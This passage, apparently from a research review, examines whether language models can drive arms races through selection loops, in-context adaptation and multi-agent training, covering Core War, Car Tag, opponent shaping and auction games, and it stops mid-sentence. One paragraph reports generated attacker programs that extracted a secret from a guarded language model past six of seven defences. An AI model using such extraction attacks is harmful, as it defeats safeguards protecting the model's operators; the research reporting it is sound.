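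Core War is a good place to look for the benefit of testing because the outcome of a battle is hard to predict from the code, and a small edit can reverse it. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from a program's source code how many human-written warriors it would beat or tie. They converted each program into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model and fitted a linear formula, which explained 46% of the variation. A better predictor might explain more, but this one left over half of the variation to be measured by running the warriors in the simulator.

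### One round, step by step

Digital Red Queen is a loop inside another loop. The outer loop begins with one warrior, $w_0$. In round $t$ it looks for the program

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(w;\ \{w_0, \dots, w_{t-1}\})\big],$$

which is the one with the highest average score in a battle against all the previous champions together. The average is over random starting positions. In round one, the new warrior faces only $w_0$. In round two it shares the memory with $w_0$ and $w_1$, in round three it has three opponents, and so on. Each champion joins the opponent archive and never changes again. Kumar and colleagues kept the old champions fixed on purpose, to make the process more stable and reduce cycling.

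The inner loop does the searching within a round. It uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. Instead of a single best program, MAP-Elites stores a grid of programs that behave differently. One axis of the grid here is the number of processes a warrior starts, and the other is the number of memory cells it uses. Each cell of the grid has room for one warrior. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

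1. It picks a stored warrior at random.
2. The language model writes a modified version.
3. The simulator runs the new version against the archive and records its score and its behaviour.
4. The new version goes into the grid cell for that behaviour if the cell is empty or holds a warrior with a lower score.

Suppose a bomber with one process scores 1.4, and the model rewrites it into a program that starts 500 processes and scores 0.9. A search that kept only the top scorer would discard the rewrite. MAP-Elites puts it in a different cell, and a later rewrite may turn it into something better than the original bomber. When Kumar and colleagues made all programs compete for a single cell, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

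The language model plays the role that random mutation plays in biology. Its prompt contains a short Redcode manual with a few example programs, followed by a request to write a new warrior or to modify an existing one so that it might perform better. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), which later reused the code, reports that one call in ten is for a new program and the rest are for modifications. The prompt does not include battle results. It also does not show the opponents, except when the program to be modified is a former champion, which can happen because all former champions go into the grid at the start of each round.

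Random mutation could in principle do the same job, but most random changes to a Redcode program break it. Earlier researchers evolved warriors that way, but Kumar and colleagues say most of those methods worked only in much smaller memories.

### What testing added

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds against fixed opponents. Without any search, a warrior written by GPT-4.1 mini beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors. They had expected a low figure because Redcode is rare in the text that models train on. When the model wrote eight warriors, 22.1% of the human-written warriors lost to at least one of them.

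Then they ran the inner loop 294 times, once for each human warrior, with 1,000 iterations per run. Of the human warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors on average, so it had mostly learned to beat the one opponent it was tested on.

The jump from 22.1% to 89.1% somewhat overstates the value of selection, because it compares a set of eight warriors with a set of 294. Each of the 294 also came out of a thousand attempts, and Kumar and colleagues give no figure for the best of a thousand independent attempts. Some of the gain may therefore come from trying more often rather than from building on survivors. The single-warrior figures, 1.7% and 27.9%, are a bit more comparable, although only the second includes ties. The difference is still large, and the model's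 weights were the same throughout.

The specialists also show why an arms race needs opponents that change. A search against one fixed program selects only for beating that program, whether or not the result works against others.

### Twenty rounds against a growing archive

In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran the full method from 96 human-written starting warriors. They varied the archive's length, $K$, to see how much the archive mattered. A new warrior faced only the latest champion with $K=1$, the last three with $K=3$, and the last ten with $K=10$.

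Kumar and colleagues measured generality, which they define as the share of 317 human-written warriors that a champion beats or ties. The search scored each warrior only against its own predecessors, so it didn't directly reward success against the human-written ones. Generality still rose over the rounds for every value of $K$. One champion beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4%, but they chose it as an example of a strong warrior, and it isn't typical. Another champion combined replication and bombing in one program.

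The result from Kumar and colleagues is probably the best evidence for the view that selection is enough. A sequence of opponents, all but the first written by the same frozen model, led to programs that could also handle unfamiliar opponents. The cause is somewhat uncertain, because later champions came from more search as well as facing more varied opponents. Each round started from all the earlier champions, so progress carried over between rounds. A run that spent the same total number of tests on a single unchanging opponent would separate the two explanations, but Kumar and colleagues don't report one.

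Kumar and colleagues also profiled each warrior's behaviour by its scores against every human program in the collection. Over the rounds, these profiles became more alike across the 96 lineages and changed less and less within each one. The slowdown within a lineage is partly built into the method, because each new opponent makes less difference as the number of opponents grows. The convergence between lineages is more surprising, since they began with different warriors and never met. Their source code did not become more alike, so the model seems to have reached similar behaviour through different programs. Kumar and colleagues compare this with the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately to meet similar needs.

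The convergence is weak. It doesn't appear in every run and is visible only when many runs are combined, and on the curves that Kumar and colleagues fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Still, it matters for the comparison with hide-and-seek, where the agents developed distinct moves and countermoves, such as climbing a ramp and then locking the ramps. If the warriors are all slowly approaching one good all-round behaviour, their sequence may look more like steady improvement at the game. Kumar and colleagues do not divide their lineages into phases, so it is hard to tell how many times the strategy changed.

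The archive had its clearest effect on cycles, which are sets of three champions from the same run in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer cycles in total with $K=10$ than with $K=1$. This makes sense, because a warrior that adopts a tactic an older champion could beat loses points when it faces ten opponents, but not when it faces only the latest champion.

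The archive does not rule cycles out, though. The search scores each warrior in one battle with all its opponents at once, whereas the count of cycles comes from battles between two. A warrior can do well in the crowd and still lose to one of its members. And since generality rose even with $K=1$, a long archive doesn't seem to be necessary for progress. It mainly prevents some of the going round in circles. (The lineages with $K=1$ were not completely without a memory of their past either, because the old champions still went into the grid as material for new programs.)

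### Thousands of candidates in twenty rounds

Kumar and colleagues don't state how many rounds the 96 lineages ran or how many programs each round tested, but other figures in the paper allow an estimate. They average one result over 1,920 grids from the full runs, which makes 20 rounds per lineage if there was one grid per round. In that case, their "full method", with $K=10$, must have dropped the oldest champions in the second half of a run. The experiment with fixed opponents used 1,000 iterations per round. If the full runs did too, each lineage tested about 20,000 candidates, for a total of 1.92 million. Donaghy and Rastogi allowed only 250 model calls per round when they reran the method. At that rate, the totals would be 5,000 candidates per lineage and 480,000 overall.

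At 20 simulated battles per candidate, one lineage would need 100,000 to 400,000 battles. Agents in hide-and-seek took roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times as many episodes to learn box surfing, a far smaller gap than if we counted only rounds.

### Letting the model read its opponent

A selection loop can also give the model information about the other side. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) did this about six months before Digital Red Queen, in a game with two different roles. In Car Tag, a pursuer chases an evader across an endless plane. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader can turn freely. The pursuer has 1,000 time steps to catch the evader. An evader caught after 300 steps scores 0.3 and its pursuer 0.7, and final scores are averaged over 100 games from random positions.

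The model, GPT-4o, did not steer either agent itself. It wrote programs that choose a direction at each step, beginning from one simple human-written program per side and continuing until each side had 250. Dharna and colleagues compared four ways of organising this:

- Vanilla self-play keeps one current program per side. The model gets both programs and the score between them and rewrites the evader. Then it does the same for the pursuer, and the cycle repeats.
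- Novelty-search self-play stores every program that is different enough from those it already has, however badly it plays. The model sees a pair of opposing programs, their score and some similar programs, and has to write something distinct from all of them.
- Quality-diversity self-play asks for new programs in the same way. If the result is too similar to a stored program, however, the two compete and only the better one stays.
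- The open-loop version gives the model an earlier program and asks for another one, without telling it how anything performed.

The quality-diversity version resembles MAP-Elites, but nobody has to choose the axes of a grid. A text-embedding model finds the stored program most similar to the new one, and the language model judges whether the new program is novel. Dharna and colleagues use an analogy from nature to explain why it helps to compare only similar solutions. A search for fast animals should keep fast ants as well as fast cheetahs, but it would keep no ants if they had to race the cheetahs.

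The best pursuer programs simulated possible continuations of the chase or ran a small genetic algorithm to find a good course. The best evaders used simple rules, such as predicting where the pursuer would be next and moving away from that point. In a final tournament between each method's champions and several human-written programs, only quality-diversity self-play had both strong pursuers and strong evaders, but the differences between methods were too small to rule out chance.

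Two details of this tournament complicate the case for selection. The open-loop version produced pursuers better than two of the human-written ones without any feedback. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned good control programs from textbooks and public code. Vanilla self-play, which stores no archive and relies on the model to use the two programs and the score, produced the highest-rated evader. This is weaker evidence that reading is enough than it seems, because Dharna and colleagues chose each method's champions by a tournament among all the programs it had produced, so selection still took place at the end.

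The benefit of feedback was much clearer in Dharna and colleagues' second game, in which one program tries to get a secret out of a guarded language model. The three methods with feedback found ways past six of seven defences, while the open-loop version reliably got past two. The model's existing ideas were apparently not enough here. Dharna and colleagues also had the model write new defences, which stopped a fixed set of 18 earlier attackers within ten attempts, but the attackers were not then revised in response, so the exchange was short.

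Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, linked reading and selection more closely. Their method keeps a growing population of checkers programs, and in each round every program plays every other 1,000 times. From the results, the method computes the population's Nash equilibrium, which is how often to use each program so that an opponent can gain as little as possible. If three programs beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses each a third of the time. A combined program then picks one program from the population at random before each game, with these probabilities. The language model reads the combined program's complete code and writes several programs to beat it, and the one that wins most often over 1,000 games joins the population.

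Bachrach and colleagues did 20 runs of five rounds each with a small open model, CodeLlama-7b. Each run began with three programs and ended with eight, so if the new programs had been no better than the old, the three originals would have made up 37.5% of the equilibrium. The originals made up about 25%, so the new programs were better, but not by much. Bachrach and colleagues report no games against outside opponents. A related system, *PolicyEvolve* (2025), adds explanations of its best earlier programs to the model's prompt and accepts a new program once it wins over 60% of its games.

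### Does selection count as adaptation in context?

The main objection to treating Digital Red Queen as evidence is that its language model doesn't adapt to opponents. The model receives a program to improve, but no information about who the opponents are or how the program did against them. The old champions don't change either. Only a single line of stored programs adapts, and it does so through the selection loop. On this objection, the experiment shows that evolutionary search works better when a language model supplies the mutations, which has little to do with two sides learning from each other in context.

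The systems differ in how exposed they are to it:

| System | What the model reads | What the outside program does | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues | A manual and, usually, one program to modify | Tests each version and keeps the best of each kind | One lineage of warriors |
| Vanilla self-play, Dharna and colleagues | Both current programs and their score | Plays the games and reports the score | Pursuer and evader, in turn |
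| Checkers, Bachrach and colleagues | The code of a mixture of earlier programs | Keeps the best of several candidates | One population of programs |

The objection is largely right about the model in Digital Red Queen. If someone replaced all the opponents in the simulator halfway through a round, and the loop then picked the same stored program to modify, the model would get the same prompt and be likely to write the same range of programs. The change could affect the model only indirectly, once different programs had begun to survive and appear in its prompts. The model does learn how to write Redcode from a manual in its context, but what it learns there is the same in every round and has nothing to do with opponents.

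Defenders of the view can reply that the agents in hide-and-seek also needed an external optimiser, because they learned to counter ramps only through PPO's changes to their weights. In Digital Red Queen, the model's rewrites take the place of random exploration, the stored programs replace the weights, and the selection loop replaces PPO. Anyone who says that the hide-and-seek agents had an arms race can't reasonably deny that the warriors had one just because something outside them did the selecting.

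I.e., the reply answers one question and leaves another open.

Selection is a legitimate way to get an arms race while every weight stays fixed. But Digital Red Queen provides little evidence on whether language models can produce one by learning from their context, because its model never learns about its opponents. Jack Clark, who discusses the experiment in Import AI (2026), expects competitive pressure to drive a sustained, broad evolution of AI systems. That may happen, but in this experiment the pressure improved only what the model had written.

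Both players in Core War have the same task, so one lineage can supply both sides, which makes the complaint about a single lineage weaker than it sounds. Each champion beats its predecessors and then becomes a target for its successor. Hide-and-seek similarly used a single network to play all the hiders and all the seekers. The more important difference is that a warrior's opponents stay fixed during the search for a way to beat them. In hide-and-seek, both teams changed with every weight update, so a strategy could become outdated while an agent was still learning it. As a next step, Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many agents evolve at the same time. Tournaments in which rival models revise their programs between rounds, such as CodeClash, come closer to this.

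Donaghy and Rastogi took a similar step with the Digital Red Queen code. They ran four lineages in parallel, each with a different language model: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each round, they added each lineage's champion to the opponents of the other three. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the four lineages together about as many model calls as a single lineage made alone.

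With Sonnet 4.6, the best champions beat or tied 77.5% of a set of human-written warriors when the model worked alone, 82.5% when it worked with three copies of itself, and 85% in the mixed group. The mixed group also did best for the other three models. But Sonnet's results in both group conditions varied by about nine or ten percentage points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The conditions differed more in the variety of programs they produced. The mixed group filled 80.6% of the grid's cells, compared with 63% for a lone model and 59% for four copies of one model.

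The extra variety may have come from an exchange of code between the lineages rather than from competition with new opponents. The lineages also put each other's champions into empty cells of their own grids, where their own model could modify them. Either way, the result points to a limit of the selection loop, which can keep only what some model has generated. Four copies of one model, which share the same tendencies, produced no more variety than one copy.

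## The view that adaptation to opponents must be trained in

A selection loop improves a model's programs but doesn't make the model better at dealing with an opponent. Supporters of a third view think a language model adapts well to opponents in context only after weight updates have taught it how, through games against many different players. On this view, developers can then freeze the weights, and the model will work out how to beat a new opponent within a few rounds.

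The models would still be frozen during the contest, so an arms race between them would count as adaptation in context. But the failures of a model not trained to adapt to opponents would be weak evidence about what frozen models can do.

### Two time scales

On this view, an agent with policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ learns at two speeds. Training changes the weights $\theta$ slowly, over many thousands of games, while the context $c$ changes with every move. If the training reward depends on how well the agent plays late in a series of games, the weight updates will favour ways of using the early games that improve play in the later ones. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn.

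*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies the idea to tasks without an opponent. Its method, LaMer, trains a language model across several attempts at a task. After training, the model adapts by writing reflections on its attempts, with no further weight updates. LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated web shop.

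Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, added opponents. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on series of three games against one fixed opponent from a varied pool. The model isn't told which opponent it faces. After each game it writes a reflection, which it rereads in the next. If $R_n$ is the result of game $n$, and $R_0 = 0$, the training objective adds up the improvements from game to game:

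$$(R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3.$$

Everything except the last result cancels out, so the model can afford to lose two games while it finds out how its opponent plays.

In noughts and crosses against a search program, the trained model succeeded in 67.2% of final games, compared with 24.2% for prompted reflection without training and 41.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same game. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative, because it suggests that training a model to adapt helps beyond training it to play the game. In Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game, training made almost no difference (65.6% against 64.8%), but 65.6% was the theoretical maximum against those opponents.

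It is less clear how much of the gain comes from reading the opponent. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model's reflection includes advice to avoid illegal moves and start in the centre, which is good advice against any opponent. They also report that the model's share of draws against a stronger search program absent from training rose from 81.2% to 100% over a series. But perfect defence in noughts and crosses doesn't depend on the opponent either.

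### Memory with and without fine-tuning

A comparison in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) bears more directly on memory. Copies of Gemma 3-12B, a mid-sized open model, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without a description of the game, so they had to discover its rules by trial and error. Each agent had a retrieval memory, which stores summaries of earlier rounds and brings back those most relevant to the current one. The goal was the Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect.

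Agents with the memory but no fine-tuning (further training of an existing model's weights) did not converge well on equilibrium play, though they trended slightly toward it. Fine-tuning made equilibrium play 11.15% more probable.

This is weak support for the view. The fine-tuning included questions about what to do if the other player chose a given action, and rewarded the known correct answer. A model that has learned to answer "defect" can reach this equilibrium without responding to its opponent's moves. The slight trend among the untrained agents is also weak evidence against the view, since their memory apparently had some effect.

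Huh and Mohapatra report one further result that supports this view and one that counts against it. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, they fine-tuned one player against an untrained copy. The fine-tuned player did much better, presumably because the untrained one was predictable. But the players met in a single game, after two rounds of messages, so the untrained model had hardly any history to learn from. When they paired fine-tuned and untrained models in several games, again with messages, the pairs reached the intended outcomes in all of them. They found this very surprising and attributed it partly to the untrained model's existing reasoning ability.

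### Shaping an opponent that learns

In *MAGE*, the opponents never learn. When opponents do learn, an agent can try to influence what they learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning methods for doing this. In LOLA (2018), an agent uses an explicit model of its opponent to predict how its actions will affect the opponent's next weight update. In M-FOS (2022), an agent learns to influence the opponent's learning without such a model.

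Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, brought the idea to language models. One of their games is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the shaper's first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Shaper defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating in each round, whatever the other player does. So two learners that treat each other as a fixed part of the environment both learn to defect, and earn one point each.

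A shaper can change this by making its next move depend on the opponent's last one. Suppose it always defects after the opponent defects, but cooperates with probability $p$ after the opponent cooperates. The opponent earns 3 more points whenever the shaper cooperates, so by cooperating it gives up 1 point now for an expected gain of $3p$ in the next round. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if $p > 1/3$. At $p = 0.5$, an opponent that always cooperates averages 1.5 per round, compared with 1 from defecting, and the shaper averages 3.5. As $p$ falls toward one third, the opponent's average approaches 1 and the shaper's approaches 3.67. Below one third, a well-informed opponent would go back to defecting.

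Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion weights, using PPO, the algorithm used in hide-and-seek. One copy, the opponent, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five episodes, so its reward included the effects of its play on the opponent's learning. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a running count of outcomes over all five episodes, while the opponent's contained only the last round's moves.

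After training, each pair played 100 test games. Average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

(In chicken, each player would rather drive straight at the other than swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. In the stag hunt, hunting a stag together pays best, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing.)

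The stag hunt shows that shaping can also help the opponent. The prisoner's dilemma result is stranger, because a well-informed opponent would not let the shaper average 3.96. The two averages imply that the shaper defected while the opponent cooperated in about 97 of every 100 rounds, although the opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply. It then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, before slowly reducing it further. When the opponent started out less cooperative, the shaper had to reward it for longer before exploiting it.

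An agent that could read and use a record of the whole game would probably notice within a few rounds that its cooperation was earning nothing. This opponent had no such record, and it kept cooperating as its weight updates had trained it to, with a payoff of 0.10. Training in multi-agent play can leave a model worse at dealing with an opponent, at least when the training doesn't also teach the model to use its context.

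The shaper's richer prompt does not by itself explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a running count of the current episode's outcomes, both players still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, and neither gained a clear advantage in matching pennies. This supports the view, because the information did not help the model without training over a longer horizon. But the model was very small and had to answer with a single token (a word or fragment of a word), so it had no room to reason about what the counts meant.

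### From best reply to extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the opponent being shaped learns from its context instead of through its weights. The agents are small recurrent networks (an older type of model that reads a sequence step by step) with no training on language. They play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

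Each learning agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a simple random opponent. Weis and colleagues define each random opponent by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and draw all five at random. The learner gets no label identifying its opponent.

Under these conditions, no single plan works well against every opponent. Constant defection earns 1.8 per round against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what the learner does, but almost nothing after the first round against one that copies the learner's last move. Weight updates therefore favour networks that identify the opponent in the early rounds and then play a good reply. Weis and colleagues call this behaviour an in-context best response.

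They trained agents with two algorithms. One is A2C, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is their own. A PPI agent learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move it simulates the next 15 rounds with this model to estimate the value $\hat Q$ of each action. It then adjusts its predicted probability $p$ of taking action $a$ after history $x$:

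$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta \hat Q(x,a)}, \qquad \beta = 0.01.$$

Because $\beta$ is so small, when one action is expected to score ten points more than its alternative, the odds of choosing it rise by only about 10%. But the agent then retrains its model on all the games so far, so these small shifts can add up over 30 phases. The model learns from 800,000 games in total, including the initial games between random opponents.

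To find out how in-context learning affects the contest, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against random opponents only, and it learned to find the best reply within a game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it.

The new agent learned extortion, which works like the shaping example above. It cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the frozen agent, and took the larger share. In this game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so the simple rule with probability $p$ works whenever $p$ is above one half and earns the extorter up to 1.5 points per round. In the experiment, the A2C extorter earned about 1.25 and the PPI extorter about 0.9. Both earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but the PPI extorter earned less than the 1 point per round that each player would get from mutual cooperation.

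The frozen agent could be extorted because it adapted. An agent that looks for the best reply will find that it does better by giving in, so extortion works on it but not on an agent that always defects.

In the last step, two extorters played each other, and both kept learning. Each made its cooperation depend on the other's, so each had a reason to cooperate more. They became more cooperative within a game, and weight updates reinforced the change from one game to the next. PPI agents ended up cooperating. A2C agents also became more cooperative at first, but in some runs they returned to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

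With the full mixture of opponents from the start, both algorithms produced cooperation without this staging. Weis and colleagues then tested two changes to the set-up. In one, they told each agent whom it was facing, by giving it a random opponent's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. In the other, they removed the random opponents. Both changes led to mutual defection, which gives a reward of 0 per round instead of 1, for both algorithms over ten random seeds. An agent that knows its opponent from the outset doesn't need to learn from the early rounds, and an agent that only ever meets one other learner has no variety of opponents to learn from. In either case, it never learns to adapt in the way that makes extortion, and later cooperation, possible.

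This is the clearest evidence that varied opponents can teach a network to adapt in context. Its relevance to arms races is less clear. The agents went from best reply to extortion to cooperation, but weight updates produced the shifts to extortion and cooperation, and the researchers had arranged the steps. The sequence also ended in cooperation, which is not possible between opponents in hide-and-seek.

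### Whether ordinary training already supplies it

The experiments so far show that training can produce adaptation in context, but not that adaptation requires it. The networks of Weis and colleagues started from random weights, so they could learn to adapt only from the training games. A language model has already been trained on text about many conflicts and negotiations. Its developers then give it further training, called post-training, which commonly includes reinforcement learning on varied tasks such as mathematics and programming. Weis and colleagues note that large general models already learn in context and are trained on diverse tasks and behaviours. If this diversity has the same effect as the random opponents, specialised multi-agent training may be unnecessary.

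The best evidence that adaptation need not be trained in, at least for simple opponents, comes from *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026). In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B played rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, with 300 rounds per game and 20 games per program. The models received only a prompt, closely based on the instructions given to 411 people in an earlier experiment with the same programs.

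Some of the programs chose 90% of their moves by a fixed pattern, such as playing whatever would have beaten the other player's previous move. Against these, the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did and approached the best possible win rate sooner. They did so with frozen weights and no training from the experimenters, which refutes the strongest form of the view. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on, possibly because it couldn't make use of a long history. Every model, like the human players, did no better than chance against the most complex pattern.

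The other programs adapted by using patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one and counter it. A player can beat such a program by thinking one step further. If the program predicts rock, it will play paper, so the player should choose scissors. Wang and colleagues found that both people and models could do this only to a limited extent. They also searched for short computer programs that predicted each player's choices. The programs that best fitted the stronger models tracked the opponent's habits in more detail than the one that best fitted people, but none accounted for the opponent tracking the player in return. As Wang and colleagues stress, these fitted programs are hypotheses about behaviour, and they don't show how a language model actually chooses.

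The instructions may have made the adaptive programs harder to beat. They told the human players that each program's strategy was fixed, and the models' prompts were based on these instructions. An adaptive program's strategy is fixed only in the sense that its rule for adapting never changes, and a player who is told it is fixed may not suspect that the program is adapting to their moves.

An older model did poorly on a similar test. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) reports 50-round games of rock-paper-scissors between GPT-4.1 and programs that predict its next move. GPT-4.1 won 0.118 points per round against a program that looked for simpler patterns in its moves, but lost 0.215 points per round to one that tracked longer patterns. It could have averaged zero losses by choosing at random, so it either did not detect that it was predictable or did not act on it.

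This leaves a weaker form of the view, in which ordinary training may teach a model to exploit a fixed habit but not to deal with an opponent that adapts to it. The second ability is the one that matters for an arms race. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty: opponents that revise their strategies at the same time keep changing the environment.

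Even this weaker form may already be out of date. The four models that Wang and colleagues tested were released in 2025. In Anthropic's contests over a shared backend, newer Claude models were much better than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at ending a conflict with rivals that were also reacting to them, which suggests that something in their training improved how they deal with other agents. But ending a conflict is a different skill from winning one. And because AI companies publish few details of their post-training, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from general training or from the practice against other agents that supporters of this view recommend.

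## Do agents answer a changed opponent or merely drift?

All three views need agents that pass the first test by responding to an opponent's changes. Watching the agents is not enough to show this, because agents that revise their strategies independently also produce a long series of different strategies. The agents face a similar difficulty, because the payoff an agent sees after a revision also depends on what everyone else changed in the same round.

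### Why payoffs mislead when everyone revises

A first-price auction lets us state the problem exactly. Four bidders each have a private value for an item, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder with value $v$ who wins with bid $b$ earns $v-b$, and the losers earn nothing. A bidder who bids its full value earns nothing even if it wins, so a sensible bidder bids less.

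To find out how much less, suppose the other three each bid a fraction $\beta$ of their values. A bid of $b$ beats one rival if that rival's value is below $b/\beta$, and it beats all three with probability $(b/\beta)^3$. The expected payoff is

$$(v-b)\left(\frac{b}{\beta}\right)^3.$$

A higher bid wins more often but earns less per win. Setting the derivative of expected profit to zero gives $3(v-b)=b$, so the best bid is $b=0.75v$. If all four bidders bid three quarters of their values, none can gain by changing, so the auction is in equilibrium.

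Now suppose an agent bids 0.8 times its value while its three rivals bid only half of theirs. Between rounds the agent moves to 0.75, and so do the rivals, for whom this is also an improvement. The agent's average payoff per auction in each case is:

| | Rivals bid 0.5 of value | Rivals bid 0.75 of value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bids 0.8 of value | 0.077 | 0.047 |
| Agent bids 0.75 of value | 0.092 | 0.050 |

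The agent's revision raises its payoff in both columns. But the agent sees only the top left and bottom right figures, so its payoff seems to fall by a third, and it may well go back to its old rule. If the changes ran in the opposite direction, a harmful revision would look like a success.

Luck makes this worse. At equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.6 and wins 51% of the time. In another 37% of auctions, it loses but would have won with a bid of 0.72. An agent that thinks about one of those losses is likely to conclude that it should bid more, although a bid of 0.72 earns less on average than a bid of 0.6 (0.07 compared with 0.10).

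Cooperating agents have a similar problem. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, point out that a harmful skill can get credit just for being present when the team succeeds. They repeat each task several times with the same written skills and compare the runs. That isn't enough among competitors, because the others' skills are changing too. The difficulty also arises outside language models. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that when several learners update at once, their strategies may cycle or behave chaotically instead of settling.

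### Testing a revision before adopting it

Zhang and colleagues, cited earlier on opponents that revise simultaneously, had four agents play this auction. Each agent keeps up to five written skills, each pairing a condition with a rule to follow when it holds. A generation, or one round as the term is used here, is 20 auctions followed by a chance to revise the skills. One frozen model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, places every bid, summarises each agent's experience and proposes the revisions. The starting skills include a naive rule, such as bidding 0.9 times the value.

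In the OASE method, the model proposes four edited versions of an agent's skills per generation. A program then compares each version with the current skills in 64 pairs of simulated auctions. Within a pair, both versions get the same random values, the same memory and the same opponents, which the program picks from the populations of up to eight recent generations. This opponent archive serves the same purpose as the one in Core War. A version qualifies if it earns on average at least 0.005 more than the current skills. If several qualify, the choice also favours skills worded differently from the other agents'. If none qualifies, the agent keeps its current skills.

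Pairing deals with the credit problem because it compares payoffs within a single column of the table above. In the auction, it also halved the variance of the estimated gain.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran agents that revised by reflecting on their own records and adopted the result without a test. Both groups had the same model and starting skills, and each run lasted 15 generations. They also tried a second game, Cournot competition, in which four firms each decide how much to produce, knowing only their own costs, and the price falls as total output rises. The averages over 20 runs were:

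| | Tested revisions | Reflection alone |
|---|---|---|
| Auction: final distance from equilibrium | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| Auction: gain from deviating | 0.0101 | 0.0486 |
| Auction: revisions adopted per generation, out of 4 | 0.78 | 3.98 |
| Cournot: final distance from equilibrium | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Cournot: response to own cost (equilibrium = 1) | 0.887 | 0.521 |
| Cournot: revisions adopted per generation, out of 4 | 0.73 | 4.00 |

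The gain from deviating is how much more a new strategy could earn against the final population. It was estimated with a limited search, so a better search might find larger gains. At equilibrium each bidder earns an average of 0.05 per auction. If the gains are also per auction, a newcomer could have earned nearly 0.05 more against the agents that only reflected, so their bidding had become quite easy to exploit.

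In the auction, reflection alone made agents drift away from good play. In Cournot competition, both groups moved closer to equilibrium, by 0.044 with testing and 0.028 without, and their final distances from it differed only slightly. Zhang and colleagues plot standard errors for the auction results but report no significance test for either game.

It is less clear that the tested agents were answering their opponents. In the auction, they mostly stayed close to a starting point that was already fairly good, so agents that never revised anything might have done about as well. Zhang and colleagues warn that a gate can appear to work just by keeping the population from changing. They didn't test OASE without the gate, so their results don't show whether rejecting revisions is what helped.

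Some of the revisions that did get through may have been lucky. On the more favourable reading of the variance that Zhang and colleagues report, an average over 64 pairs has a standard error of about 0.003, so a revision that makes no difference would have roughly a 5% chance of reaching 0.005. With four versions for each of four agents, that would be about 0.7 adoptions per generation from luck alone, and the actual figure was 0.78. (The calculation assumes that useless revisions vary as much as the ones they measured.)

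The games are also a poor place to look for answers to an opponent. In the derivation above, $\beta$ dropped out of the result. As long as every rival bids a fixed fraction of at least three quarters, the best reply is 0.75 of the value, whatever those fractions are. Something similar holds in Cournot competition. If each extra unit of output lowers the price by $B$, a firm with cost $c$ that expects the others to produce $Q$ in total does best with

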